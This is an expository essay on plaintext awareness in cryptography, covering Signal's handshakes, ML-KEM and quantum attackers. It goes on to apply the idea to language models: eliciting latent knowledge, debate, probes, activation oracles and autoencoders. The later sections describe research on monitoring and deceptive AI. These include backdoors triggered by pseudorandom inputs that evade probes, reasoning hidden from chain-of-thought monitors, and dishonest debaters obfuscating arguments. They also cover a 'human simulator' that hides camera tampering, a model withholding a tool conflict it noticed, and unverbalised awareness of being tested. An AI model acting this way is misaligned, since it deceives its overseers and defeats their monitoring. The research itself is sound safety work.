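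X3DH doesn't use public-key encryption, so plaintext awareness doesn't come up directly. But Bob might send a group element without knowing its exponent, which raises the same problem. Vatandas, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) published what they believe is the first formal study of Signal's deniability, and found that a proof requires strong assumptions about the group. According to Fiedler and Janson, the 2021 proof also relies on users proving, when they register, that they know their long-term secret keys, much as in the 2003 definition of plaintext awareness.

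The main assumption is extended knowledge of Diffie–Hellman (EKDH). Suppose someone outputs a group element Z. An extractor receives that person's random coins and another element U, and has to compute the Diffie–Hellman secret of U and Z. In the group modulo 23, if Z = 13 and U = 8, the secret is 12. The extractor may fail only if nobody else could compute the secret within a given time either. Whenever extraction fails, a faking algorithm can use a random session key, because the judge can't compute the real one.

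EKDH is hard to believe unless the extractor has about as much time as the judge. Suppose Bob got Z from a friend, along with a puzzle that takes a day to solve and reveals the exponent. An extractor that stops after an hour fails, but a judge with a week can solve the puzzle, compute the real session key and recognise the fake. Any doubt about EKDH carries over to the theorems that assume it.

PQXDH, which replaced X3DH, adds a key encapsulation mechanism (KEM), a form of public-key encryption that delivers a random secret. Bob encapsulates a secret under one of Alice's KEM keys, and it goes into the session key with the others. The purpose is to keep messages confidential if someone records them now and decrypts them later with a quantum computer. Fiedler and Janson prove deniability under these knowledge assumptions:

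| Who wants to deny | The other party | X3DH | PQXDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | follows the protocol | none | none |
| Alice | cheats, but generated its keys honestly | K2DH | K2DH and PA1 |
| Alice | cheats in any way | EKDH | EKDH and PA1 |
| Bob | cheats, but generated its keys honestly | none | none |
| Bob | cheats in any way | EKDH | EKDH |

(K2DH is a relative of EKDH in which the extractor has to find two secrets at once. The proofs that use either assumption also treat the hash as a random oracle.)

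The deniability argument uses PA1 only for Alice, because someone faking her side has to recover the secret from Bob's ciphertext without her KEM key. Bob's side doesn't need it, since whoever fakes his messages creates the ciphertext and so already has the secret.

PQXDH is also less deniable for Alice for a reason unrelated to extraction. She signs each one-time KEM key, and nobody else can forge her signature. A faker could copy a signed key from an earlier conversation, but a judge who had seen that conversation would notice the reuse, because Alice uses each key only once. The proofs for Alice's side therefore require a signature that the judge has never seen. In X3DH, Alice uses the same signed key for many conversations, so copying it would not expose the fake.

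### Whether ML-KEM is plaintext aware

Signal's KEM is Kyber, which the United States standardised with small changes as ML-KEM in 2024. Fiedler and Janson assume that the KEM is PA1. They state, without proof, that Kyber would be plaintext aware if it returned an error symbol for invalid ciphertexts, and that the version in Signal is not plaintext aware.

In ML-KEM, the sender picks a random message m and hashes it, along with a hash of the public key, to get the shared secret and the coins for encrypting m. The receiver decrypts the ciphertext, hashes the resulting message in the same way, encrypts that message again with the coins from the hash, and checks that this gives the same ciphertext. With a random oracle, an extractor can work much as it does for OAEP. It goes through the creator's hash queries, encrypts each candidate m with the corresponding coins, and compares the result with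 the ciphertext. If nothing matches, the ciphertext is almost certainly invalid.

But when a ciphertext is invalid, ML-KEM returns a hash instead of an error. The hash is computed from the ciphertext and a random value z that is part of the secret key. So if someone sends a random string, the receiver computes a secret that the sender doesn't know, just as someone who sends the number 17 in unpadded RSA doesn't know what it decrypts to. If the extractor has to return the same secret the receiver computes, ML-KEM is not plaintext aware.

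PA1 doesn't require that, because an extractor could answer each invalid ciphertext with a random secret, repeating it if the creator asks again, and nobody without z could tell the difference. Teranishi and Ogata's extractor did the same with the ciphertext C0. So in the random oracle model, how ML-KEM rejects ciphertexts seems compatible with PA1 as Fiedler and Janson define it, even though it rules out the stricter kind of plaintext awareness. But Fiedler and Janson say the deployed scheme isn't plaintext aware, so by their account the theorems that assume PA1 don't cover Signal's implementation.

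Even so, a failure of plaintext awareness doesn't automatically expose Alice. If Bob doesn't know the KEM secret, he can't encrypt a first message that Alice will accept, so she discards the session key. Fiedler and Janson can show that PA1 is necessary for deniability against cheating parties if the handshake leaves out this encrypted message, but they can't show this if the message is included.

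A judge with a quantum computer is a more serious problem. *A Comprehensive Study of the Signal Handshake Protocol* reports that PQXDH is deniable against "harvest-now-judge-later" attacks, in which such a judge examines past conversations between users who had only ordinary computers. But in July 2025, Katsumata, Niot and colleagues added a note to *Comprehensive Deniability Analysis of Signal Handshake Protocols* (2025) saying that PQXDH is not deniable against a malicious receiver if the judge is quantum. The role of EKDH suggests why. Suppose Alice, the receiver, publishes a group element without knowing its exponent. The extractor fails, and anyone faking Bob's side has to use a random session key. A quantum judge can compute the missing Diffie–Hellman secret, derive the real key with Alice's help, and see that Bob's supposed message doesn't decrypt.

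### Turning a malleable scheme into an IND-CCA2 scheme

Plaintext awareness is also useful for building other schemes. Birkett and Dent mention commitment schemes by Carmine Ventre and Ivan Visconti that use an argument like the one for SKEME. In 2014, Dana Dachman-Soled showed how to build an IND-CCA2 scheme from any scheme that is both weakly simulatable and PA1 in the strict sense used by Myers and colleagues, which requires the extractor's answers to be correct. Weak simulatability relaxes Dent's condition that ciphertexts look like noise by giving the attacker no decryption oracle.

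Damgård's scheme has both properties under the assumptions used to prove it PA1 and IND-CPA secure. So PA1 can contribute to IND-CCA2 security even when the PA1 scheme is malleable. The practical benefit is small because the full Cramer–Shoup scheme is already IND-CCA2 secure in the same groups without DHK.

### Authenticated encryption that releases plaintext early

Authenticated encryption uses one shared secret key to hide messages and detect changes to them. The receiver should check a ciphertext before using the plaintext, but a device with little memory may have to release the plaintext piece by piece before finishing the check. Elena Andreeva and colleagues (2014), in *How to Securely Release Unverified Plaintext in Authenticated Encryption*, proposed plaintext awareness as a condition for doing this safely. Their extractor has to imitate decryption without the key or the attacker's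 random coins. It receives the attacker's earlier encryption queries and the answers in their version of PA1, but not in their version of PA2.

The widely used GCM isn't PA1 when the attacker can choose the nonces. It encrypts with counter mode, in which the key and a number called a nonce determine a string of bits that the sender XORs with the message. Suppose these bits are 1010 for a certain nonce, and an attacker asks for the decryption of 1100. The true answer is 0110, but an extractor without the key has to guess, say 0011. If the attacker then asks for an encryption of 0000 with the same nonce, the answer is 1010, which shows that the guess was wrong.

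If the sender picks nonces at random, the attacker can't arrange for the nonce in its own ciphertext to come up again, so the extractor's made-up answer is safe. If the sender has already used the nonce, the extractor can work out the keystream bits from the earlier queries. So counter mode with random nonces is PA1, assuming a secure block cipher. It isn't PA2, because an attacker can flip one bit of a ciphertext it has received, and an extractor that can't see the original message can't work out what the altered ciphertext decrypts to.

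A scheme can meet even PA2 if it adds fixed bits to the message and encrypts the result with a cipher that makes any altered ciphertext decrypt to what looks like fresh random bits. The extractor can therefore return random bits. The scheme is plaintext aware even though the attacker has no idea what its altered ciphertexts decrypt to. In this setting, "plaintext aware" means that released plaintext is useless to the attacker, and the term has little to do with knowledge.

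### Quantum attackers

A quantum attacker can query a hash function on a superposition of many inputs at once. Writing down the query would measure it and disturb the attacker's computation, so an extractor can't read a list of queries as the extractors of 1994 and 1998 did. In 2019, Mark Zhandry found a way to keep a record of the queries in superposition along with the attacker. Jelle Don and colleagues later showed that, when the attacker outputs an ordinary ciphertext closely tied to a hash value, an extractor can search this record for the input with almost no disturbance. They used this to prove the security of the Fujisaki–Okamoto transformation, the general method behind ML-KEM.

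The standard-model definitions have a different difficulty, because a quantum program can get random bits by measuring its own state, so there may be no coins to hand to the extractor. In *Post-quantum Plaintext-Awareness*, Ehsan Ebrahimi and Jeroen van Wier (2022) gave six definitions for quantum attackers, which differ in how the attacker can use the decryption oracle. They showed that ordinary PA2 and IND-CPA security together don't protect against an attacker who submits superpositions of ciphertexts for decryption, but that replacing ordinary PA2 with a version that allows such queries does give this protection.

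Schemes that meet these definitions and also keep messages secret are harder to find. The Cramer–Shoup and Damgård schemes don't qualify, because a quantum computer can calculate discrete logarithms. The usual replacements are lattice problems, the basic one being learning with errors, which hides a secret vector behind linear equations with small random errors. Cryptographers had assumed that anyone who produces such equations must know the vector. In 2024, Thomas Debris-Alazard, Pouria Fallahpour and Damien Stehlé gave a quantum algorithm that lets someone produce the equations without knowing the vector, provided that learning with errors is hard. This rules out the most natural lattice counterpart to DHK for quantum ciphertext creators. It doesn't break lattice encryption, and ML-KEM's hash check still ties valid ciphertexts to a hash query.

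## Applying the definition to the output of a language model

A language model is an algorithm that takes an input and some random bits, so most of the 2004 definition applies to it. The hard part is finding a substitute for decryption.

### The parts of the definition

*Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (2025), a paper about hiding messages in generated text, defines a language model in a way that suits a cryptographic proof. The model is an efficient algorithm that takes a prompt and the tokens (words or parts of words) written so far, and returns a probability for each possible next token. A sampling procedure draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end.

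The random numbers used in these draws are the model's coins. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4, the random number 0.73 selects "no". Anyone who has the prompt, the coins and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can in principle rerun the model and get the same text. The rerun also reproduces the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes. So giving an extractor the activations saves it some computation but adds no information.

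The pairings in this table are suggestions, not an established definition, and so are the later comparisons between AI research and plaintext awareness.

| 2004 definition | Language model |
|---|---|
| Ciphertext creator | The model and its sampling procedure |
| Public key | The prompt |
| Coins | The random numbers used in sampling |
| Ciphertext | The text that comes out |
| Plaintext extractor | A procedure that receives the weights, prompt, coins and activations |
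| Plaintext | What the text means |
| Decryption with the secret key | Some independent way to establish what the text means |

In an encryption scheme, the decryption algorithm determines what each ciphertext contains, regardless of what its creator had in mind, so we can check the extractor's output against the decrypted plaintext. Ordinary prose has no such algorithm. We may be able to find a substitute, depending on whether we are asking about a text's content or its implications.

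### What a text says and what follows from it

Suppose a model writes "KHOS" in a cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet. A decoder moves the letters back and gets "HELP". The decoder doesn't depend on the model, so it can serve as the decryption algorithm. But an extractor could also ignore the model and decode the text, so its success wouldn't be evidence of what the model knows.

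An extractor can't recover the message from a securely encrypted ciphertext alone, because nobody can decrypt it without the secret key. If the extractor finds the message, it must have got it from the ciphertext's creator. With a language model, we would have to run the extractor twice, once with the weights and activations and once with only the text. Only the improvement from adding the weights and activations would count as evidence about the model. "KHOS" is "HELP" with each letter moved three places forward in the alphabet, so the extractor could decode it from the text alone. There would be no improvement, and the test wouldn't show whether the model knew the message.

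A model can also output a ciphertext without knowing the message it encrypts. If the prompt contains somebody else's ciphertext and asks the model to repeat it, the output is a valid ciphertext, but no efficient extractor can recover the message if the encryption is secure. This is the same situation as the creator that copied C0 out of the public key.

When a model's output is a program, running it can take the place of decryption. For example, a model can write a few lines of code that hash the letter "a", keep hashing the result for a billion rounds, and print the final value. An extractor could easily produce the description "hashes the letter a billion times", but there is no known way to get the printed value without doing the billion rounds. So whether the model knows what its program does depends on which description we ask for and how long the extractor may run. The choice of description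 caused the failure of KEA2, and the choice of time limit made the slow extractor for OAEP hard to interpret.

Many models now run their own programs and read the results before continuing. Under the 2004 definition, this ability corresponds to a decryption oracle, and the model's extractor would have to supply the results without running the programs.

It is harder to test whether a model knows the implications of its output. A model may know what its program prints without knowing that an attacker can exploit the program, and there is no test comparable to a decoder or a test run that can determine in general whether an attacker can. A working exploit proves that the program is vulnerable, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is safe.

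### Where the extractor could get its information

In the random-oracle definitions, ciphertext creators have to disclose their hash queries. The closest counterpart in a language model is the reasoning many models write out before they answer. Producing a valid OAEP ciphertext almost always requires making the right queries, and the extractor can confirm it has found them by recomputing the ciphertext. But written reasoning can leave out a step that affected the answer, and the reader has no similar check. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring this reasoning but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

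Under the 2003 definition, senders first register a key that can open all their later ciphertexts. Developers do something similar when they train a model to report the information it has. The 2003 scheme also includes a proof that the registered key opens the same message the receiver will read. A model's report has no such proof, so it could draw on different information from the rest of the model's output.

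PA1 gives the extractor the creator's code and coins, and a developer has the equivalent for its own models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives a reason for optimism about this approach. A model has to represent a secret internally to use it, so researchers should be able to find it in the activations.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives a cryptographic argument against relying on probes. The argument concerns a model that misbehaves on inputs selected by a pseudorandom function, which looks random to anyone without its key. An efficient probe that could predict the selected inputs could also distinguish the function from a random one, which is supposed to be impossible. However, the argument treats the model's computation of the function as a black box. A real model's weights would contain the key in some form, and an extractor that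 found it could predict the selected inputs. So the argument works only if the key is hard to extract from the weights.

Even then, the model would know, in the sense of PA1, which inputs trigger the misbehaviour, because a modified version of it could print the value it computes. The developer couldn't find that version.

Cryptographers already apply extraction to language models, but for a different purpose. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a way to verify the output of commercial language-model services. Like the extractor for the 1994 definition, its extractor reads a table of hash queries. It recovers the model's configuration and weights, with a failure probability of at most 2^(-86). In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a prover shows an auditor that a model achieves a claimed score on a given set of texts. The prover proves knowledge of the model's weights and activations. In both cases, the knowledge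 is the prover's and consists of numbers, and recovering them wouldn't reveal what the model's text means.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

AI researchers have a version of the extraction problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm that uses the predictions to find actions with good-looking results. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model "knows" about the tampering, but the predicted video doesn't show it. The problem is to train the model to report such facts.

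The obvious way to get a model to report what it knows is to ask it questions and reward the answers that people judge to be correct. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two things this might produce: a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from the available evidence. Suppose the judge's only evidence is video from a camera. If the camera works, both give the same answers. If someone has tampered with it convincingly, the direct translator reports the tampering, but the judge would reward the human simulator for reporting that nothing is wrong.

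Computational PA2 allows an extractor to give wrong answers if nobody without the secret key can detect them. The human simulator resembles such an extractor. In encryption, the holder of the secret key can still expose the errors, but with a predictive model, there may be nobody who can.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, describes the main difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. KEA2 failed for a similar reason, since its extractor had to describe the algorithm's output in a form that nobody could compute. A language model might likewise represent an event in a form that doesn't correspond to any question a person would ask.

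In a talk on the same problem, Christiano argued that a solution would be very useful even if it worked only in "straightforward" cases, where it is fairly clear what the model knows and how to put that into words for people. Researchers can create such cases deliberately. For example, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a model trained to withhold what it knows about vulnerabilities in code.

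### Ascription universality

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano had earlier tried to define when one system knows everything that another system knows. The definition compares a question-answering system A with a computation C, which could be the whole process of training a neural network and then using it. A can be slightly more powerful than C, and in the practical version A can also use C's weights and activations as a hint.

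A's beliefs are simply its answers. Since C may not answer questions at all, Christiano considers many ways of ascribing beliefs to it, including these:

- Treat C's outputs as answers to questions in some encoding.
- Assume that C is pursuing a goal and infer what it must believe. A chess program's moves might imply that it considers a pawn to be worth three tempi (moves gained).
- Ask how C's output depends on the facts. If C outputs 1 for the number 113,327, but would have output 0 if the number had been composite, then C "knows" that it is prime.

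The last method requires us to imagine that a prime number isn't prime, and Christiano wasn't sure that anyone could make this precise.

Christiano requires A to be better informed than C under every reasonable method of finding C's beliefs, rather than trying to decide which method finds the real ones. A method is reasonable if it doesn't do the "hard work" itself. That would exclude a method that factors a large number independently and then credits C with knowing the factors. Plaintext awareness needs the same restriction, which cryptographers can state as a limit on the extractor's time. Christiano relies on examples instead, and calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition.

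"Better informed" also needs a definition. Christiano writes, "I have no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief", and uses an observer's trust instead. Let E be the observer's expectations and E_A be A's. A's beliefs dominate C's if

E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about what A and C believe. If the observer learns that A puts the chance of a crash at 70% and C puts it at 20%, the observer should also put it at about 70%. Nothing about C's beliefs should give the observer a reason to depart from A's.

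This approach doesn't need decryption, so it can cover implications as well as content. But the result depends on who the observer is. An observer who knows little chemistry might trust A completely while A overlooks a danger that any chemist would see. Under the definitions that require the true plaintext, a wrong message from the extractor counts as an error no matter who trusts the extractor.

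### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even a model that knows its argument is wrong may not know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, encountered this problem while testing debate with people as the debaters. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The debaters repeatedly pick one disputed step and break it into smaller ones until they reach a step the judge can check, so the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that would bring out anything a model knows, provided it could find the answer efficiently.

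Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks some number X, and offers two statements in support:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Both debaters know that at least one statement is false, but neither can tell which. Someone who could always name a range that contains a factor could keep halving it and would find the factor after about a thousand steps. So if factoring is hard, no efficient extractor can find the flaw, even with the dishonest debater's code and coins. But an extractor can easily report that the argument is flawed. Under the extraction definition, the debater knows that there is a mistake but not where it is.

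The method also works outside number theory. To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick a statement A about as likely to be true as false, then assert both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, so is the first. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way, spreading a single mistake over more and more steps. Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were using, and judges had no obvious way to tell them from honest arguments of similar length.

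Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that nobody has to locate the mistake:

1. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a human can judge.

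The prover gains points for being right about the direction of an error and loses points for being wrong. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise. Its average gain is zero, so the hidden mistake doesn't help the prover.

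The proof shows that for every prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't noticeably distinguish from the truth. PA1 has the same structure, with a creator in place of the prover and an extractor in place of the estimator. The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover, just as the extractor needs somewhat more than the creator. The computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

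The theorem for honest provers uses its own definition of knowledge. An AI "knows" the answer, in some sense, if a single strategy from a permitted set could correctly answer, for almost all inputs, every question that might come up as the debate breaks the problem down. This excludes the dishonest debater in the RSA example, which can't identify which range contains a factor.

The argument also has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority survives even if a sixth of all the studies are worthless. A proof with a thousand essential steps is much less stable, because one mistake anywhere can ruin it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so a model may know something it can't establish in this kind of debate.

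The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. Three additional authors found the mistake and helped correct it in the July 2026 version. As with Shoup's objection to OAEP, the formal condition had to change, but the reasonable informal idea behind it survived.

### One model instead of every adversary

The definitions of plaintext awareness begin with "for every efficient creator". They describe an encryption scheme, which can be designed to reject strings from creators who don't know what the strings contain. But an English sentence is still valid when its writer doesn't understand it, so any claim about knowledge has to be about a particular model or a particular way of training models.

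For one model and one prompt, an extractor may exist trivially. Suppose the model writes a program that counts the primes below 10^12. A program that always prints the answer, 37,607,912,018, is a fast and accurate extractor, even though it doesn't use the model. A program like this exists for every fixed question with a definite answer, including questions nobody can answer yet. Lindell's warning about secrets written into code also applies here.

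In cryptography, the challenger prevents the extractor from relying on stored answers by choosing a random key after the creator and extractor are fixed. We could similarly fix the extractor and then choose the prompts at random, for example by asking for programs that count the primes below different 12-digit numbers. But the extractor could still count the primes itself, or contain a more capable model that works out the result from the program. We could detect this by comparing it with an extractor that is given only the text.

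The usual meanings of "efficient" and "negligible" also don't apply to a finished model, because they describe what happens as the key length grows, and the model has only one size. We would need explicit limits on the extractor's time and error, like those in the 1994 definition. Alternatively, we could follow Christiano and treat the whole training process as the computation. The extractor would then have to work for most of the models it might produce.

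DHK is hard to test, but with a single model, anyone who has access to it can test a particular extractor on new prompts. If the extractor succeeds where one given only the text fails, that is evidence that the model has the information, and the developer also has a way to get it out. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the information, because a better extractor might exist.

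## Experiments on what language models know about their own outputs

Outputs that have a real decoding, like "KHOS", are the easiest to test. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) examines a model that reasons in encoded text. The researchers ran the model on a plain mention of a concept, such as the astronaut Sally Ride, and recorded the activations. They subtracted the activations for random words to get a pattern typical of that concept, then looked for the pattern in the activations for the encoded reasoning. In the middle layers, the match was closest where the encoded text was about the concept.

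A decoder could have found the concept from the text alone. The activations add evidence that the model represents encoded text much like ordinary text. But the researchers had to know which concept to look for, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model usually doesn't know this.

### Facts a model can recognise but doesn't produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model has stored but doesn't state. They asked three open models with seven to nine billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. Another language model then marked the answers against a database entry, which served as the true answer.

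They measure knowledge of a fact relative to some method of scoring answers:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

Some scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities. The extractor is a probe, a simple classifier. After the model has read the question and a candidate answer, the probe uses the model's activations to estimate whether the answer is correct.

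One question in the paper is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Two of the six candidate answers are correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses"), which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. If we rank the answers by how likely the model Gemma is to generate them, "BMW" comes first and only three pairs are in the right order. If we ask Gemma whether each answer is true and rank them by the probability of "True", five pairs are in the right order. The probe gets all eight right, although Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

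On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

Such a probe is weaker than extraction in the cryptographic sense, because it can only check an answer it is given. Similarly, in a group with a pairing, anyone can check a guess about what a Damgård ciphertext contains, but this doesn't help them find a message chosen at random. If the answer is on a short list of bus manufacturers, we could extract it by running the probe on every name. This wouldn't be practical for a question about somebody's spouse, which has billions of possible answers.

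The probe ranked a correct answer first for only 32% of questions, even though the list always included one. The model's ordinary answers were correct for 21%. When the probe ranked a wrong answer first, we can't tell whether the probe failed or the model lacked the relevant information.

A classifier this simple, trained on other facts, is unlikely to encode who makes the Volvo B58, but it might detect something that merely tends to accompany correct answers. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) is about one such possibility, that these probes detect the model's judgement of an answer instead of its correctness. That would be less of a problem here than in a lie detector, because we are trying to read the model's judgement.

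### A second model that answers questions

A probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the target's activations at the placeholder positions. They trained the oracles on about a million examples of questions with known answers, such as whether a review is positive or which words came before a passage.

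They then tested them on 20 versions of Gemma that other researchers had trained to play a word game. Each version gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. The oracle received activations from prompts that didn't contain the word, along with a direct question about the secret. The word used in training was the true answer. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. (Someone who knew the list of 20 words could get 5% by guessing.)

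In another test, where models followed hidden instructions decoded from their prompts, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret that Karvonen and colleagues tested, a method that only prompts the model did better than the oracle. They also warn that their oracles often guess wrong and tend to answer even with little evidence.

A further experiment shows that an oracle's failure to report a fact is weak evidence that the model doesn't know it. The researchers trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with a favourite food, sport and so on. They then gave a model only the words "My name is" and a person's name, and asked the oracle about that person. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. But the fine-tuned models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked an open-ended question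 directly.

So asking was a much better extractor than reading the activations. One reason may be that the prompt didn't mention food, so the model didn't need to represent the person's favourite dish. A PA1 extractor has the creator's code as well as its coins, so if the creator is a language model, the extractor could use the weights to run the model and ask it. But asking was still unreliable, because the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

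### Whose knowledge the reader reports

An oracle is itself a capable language model, so it may work out an answer instead of finding it in the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much this matters, using an earlier kind of trained reader and questions from existing evaluations of such readers. For example, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the reader has to name the currency.

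The reader answered 64% of the questions correctly with the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An ordinary copy of Llama that had the text but no activations also got 64%. With another model, Ministral, the reader got 61% and the copy without activations got 68%.

Hiding the text from the reader doesn't solve the problem, because another model can recover the text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt this way. An ordinary Llama that saw only the reconstruction answered 82% of the currency questions, slightly more than the 79% answered by the reader that had the activations.

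The cryptographic definition allows this. If a copy of the model can name the currency from the same prompt, a modified version of the model can output it, so by that definition the model knows it. But the result undermines the narrower claim that the reader reveals what the model was representing when it produced its output.

A reader that knows things the target doesn't is a problem under either standard. To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained Llama on three sets of biographies of people who don't exist. In one set, the details fit what a person's name might suggest. In another, they shuffled the details among the people. In the last, the details themselves were made up, so no other model could know them. The readers hadn't seen any of these biographies. Averaged over six details, such as country of origin and favourite drink, they answered correctly this often:

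| Reader | Details that fit the name | Shuffled details | Made-up details |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activations | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Activations, no special training | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| Activations and special training | 33% | 3.5% | 0% |

Looking only at the first column, we might conclude that the trained reader was finding the biographies in the activations. It named the right country 72% of the time. But after shuffling, this fell to 3%. Given activations from the model trained on shuffled biographies, readers did better at naming the original details than the ones the model had actually learned. They seem to have been guessing from the names. (The 12% comes mostly from sports and board games. The untrained reader gives one answer for each of its layers, and Li and colleagues counted it as right if any of them was, which helps when there are few plausible answers.)

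They also reversed the experiment by training the reader on made-up biographies and giving it activations from a Llama model that had not been trained on them. A reader that reported only information from the Llama model would have scored zero, but the trained reader scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the detail. None of its correct answers came from the Llama model, though some were probably lucky guesses, since each detail had at most ten possible values.

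Shuffling, like the random key in the cryptographic game, prevents anyone from knowing the right answer in advance. Researchers sometimes train probes on random labels for a related purpose. If a probe can learn these labels, it may be memorising its training data instead of extracting information from the model.

Karvonen and colleagues also used shuffled details in their biography experiment. Trained oracles scored 14%, while an oracle without that training scored about 5%, which is evidence that the trained oracles got some information from the activations. Their training data was more varied than that of the earlier readers, which may explain the improvement. Together, the two papers suggest that a reader can report knowledge that only the target has, but does so much less often than scores on ordinary questions imply.

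Another control gives the same task to a different model. If other models could work out all the answers, a model should have no advantage in answering about itself. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models learned to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could. Karvonen and colleagues report that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) similarly found that models explain their own internals better than a different model can.

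### Descriptions that reproduce the activations

Oracles need training questions with known answers, which limits what their designers can teach them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues avoid the need for such questions in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) by using two copies of the target model. One writes a short English description of an activation, and the other tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for making the reproduction close to the original. For three Claude models, the reproductions captured 60% to 80% of the variation among activations.

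This is similar to the check in the OAEP extractor, which recomputes the ciphertext from each candidate and compares it with the real one. A match there guarantees the right message because the permutation is one-to-one, but an English description gives no such guarantee. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. For example, "the evening star" identifies Venus, although Venus isn't a star.

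Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many of the descriptions' claims about the target's input were false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reproduction more than deleting a false one did, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

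More training may not make the descriptions more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same as training continued. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. It also proposes a training method that slows the increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions could reveal, among other things, that a model had made something up without saying so. Scores on all their tests rose early in training, but further training could lower some of them.

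Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. They referred to deception only when it gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

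A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, confirmed that Opus had computed the answer in advance and showed that it also used the tool's result, though less strongly. The more interesting question is whether Opus represented its own report as misleading, and the main evidence on that is still the wording of the descriptions.

### Beliefs that nobody can check

For some questions, researchers have no known correct answer to check against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know when Opus believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and in seven of those ten, no response openly mentioned a test. The method also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both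 of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

The researchers couldn't observe the model's belief that it was being tested, so they changed things that should affect that belief. Awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them the other way. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model might merely represent the prompt as artificial, or recognise the format of a benchmark, and that either would respond to these changes in the same way as a belief.

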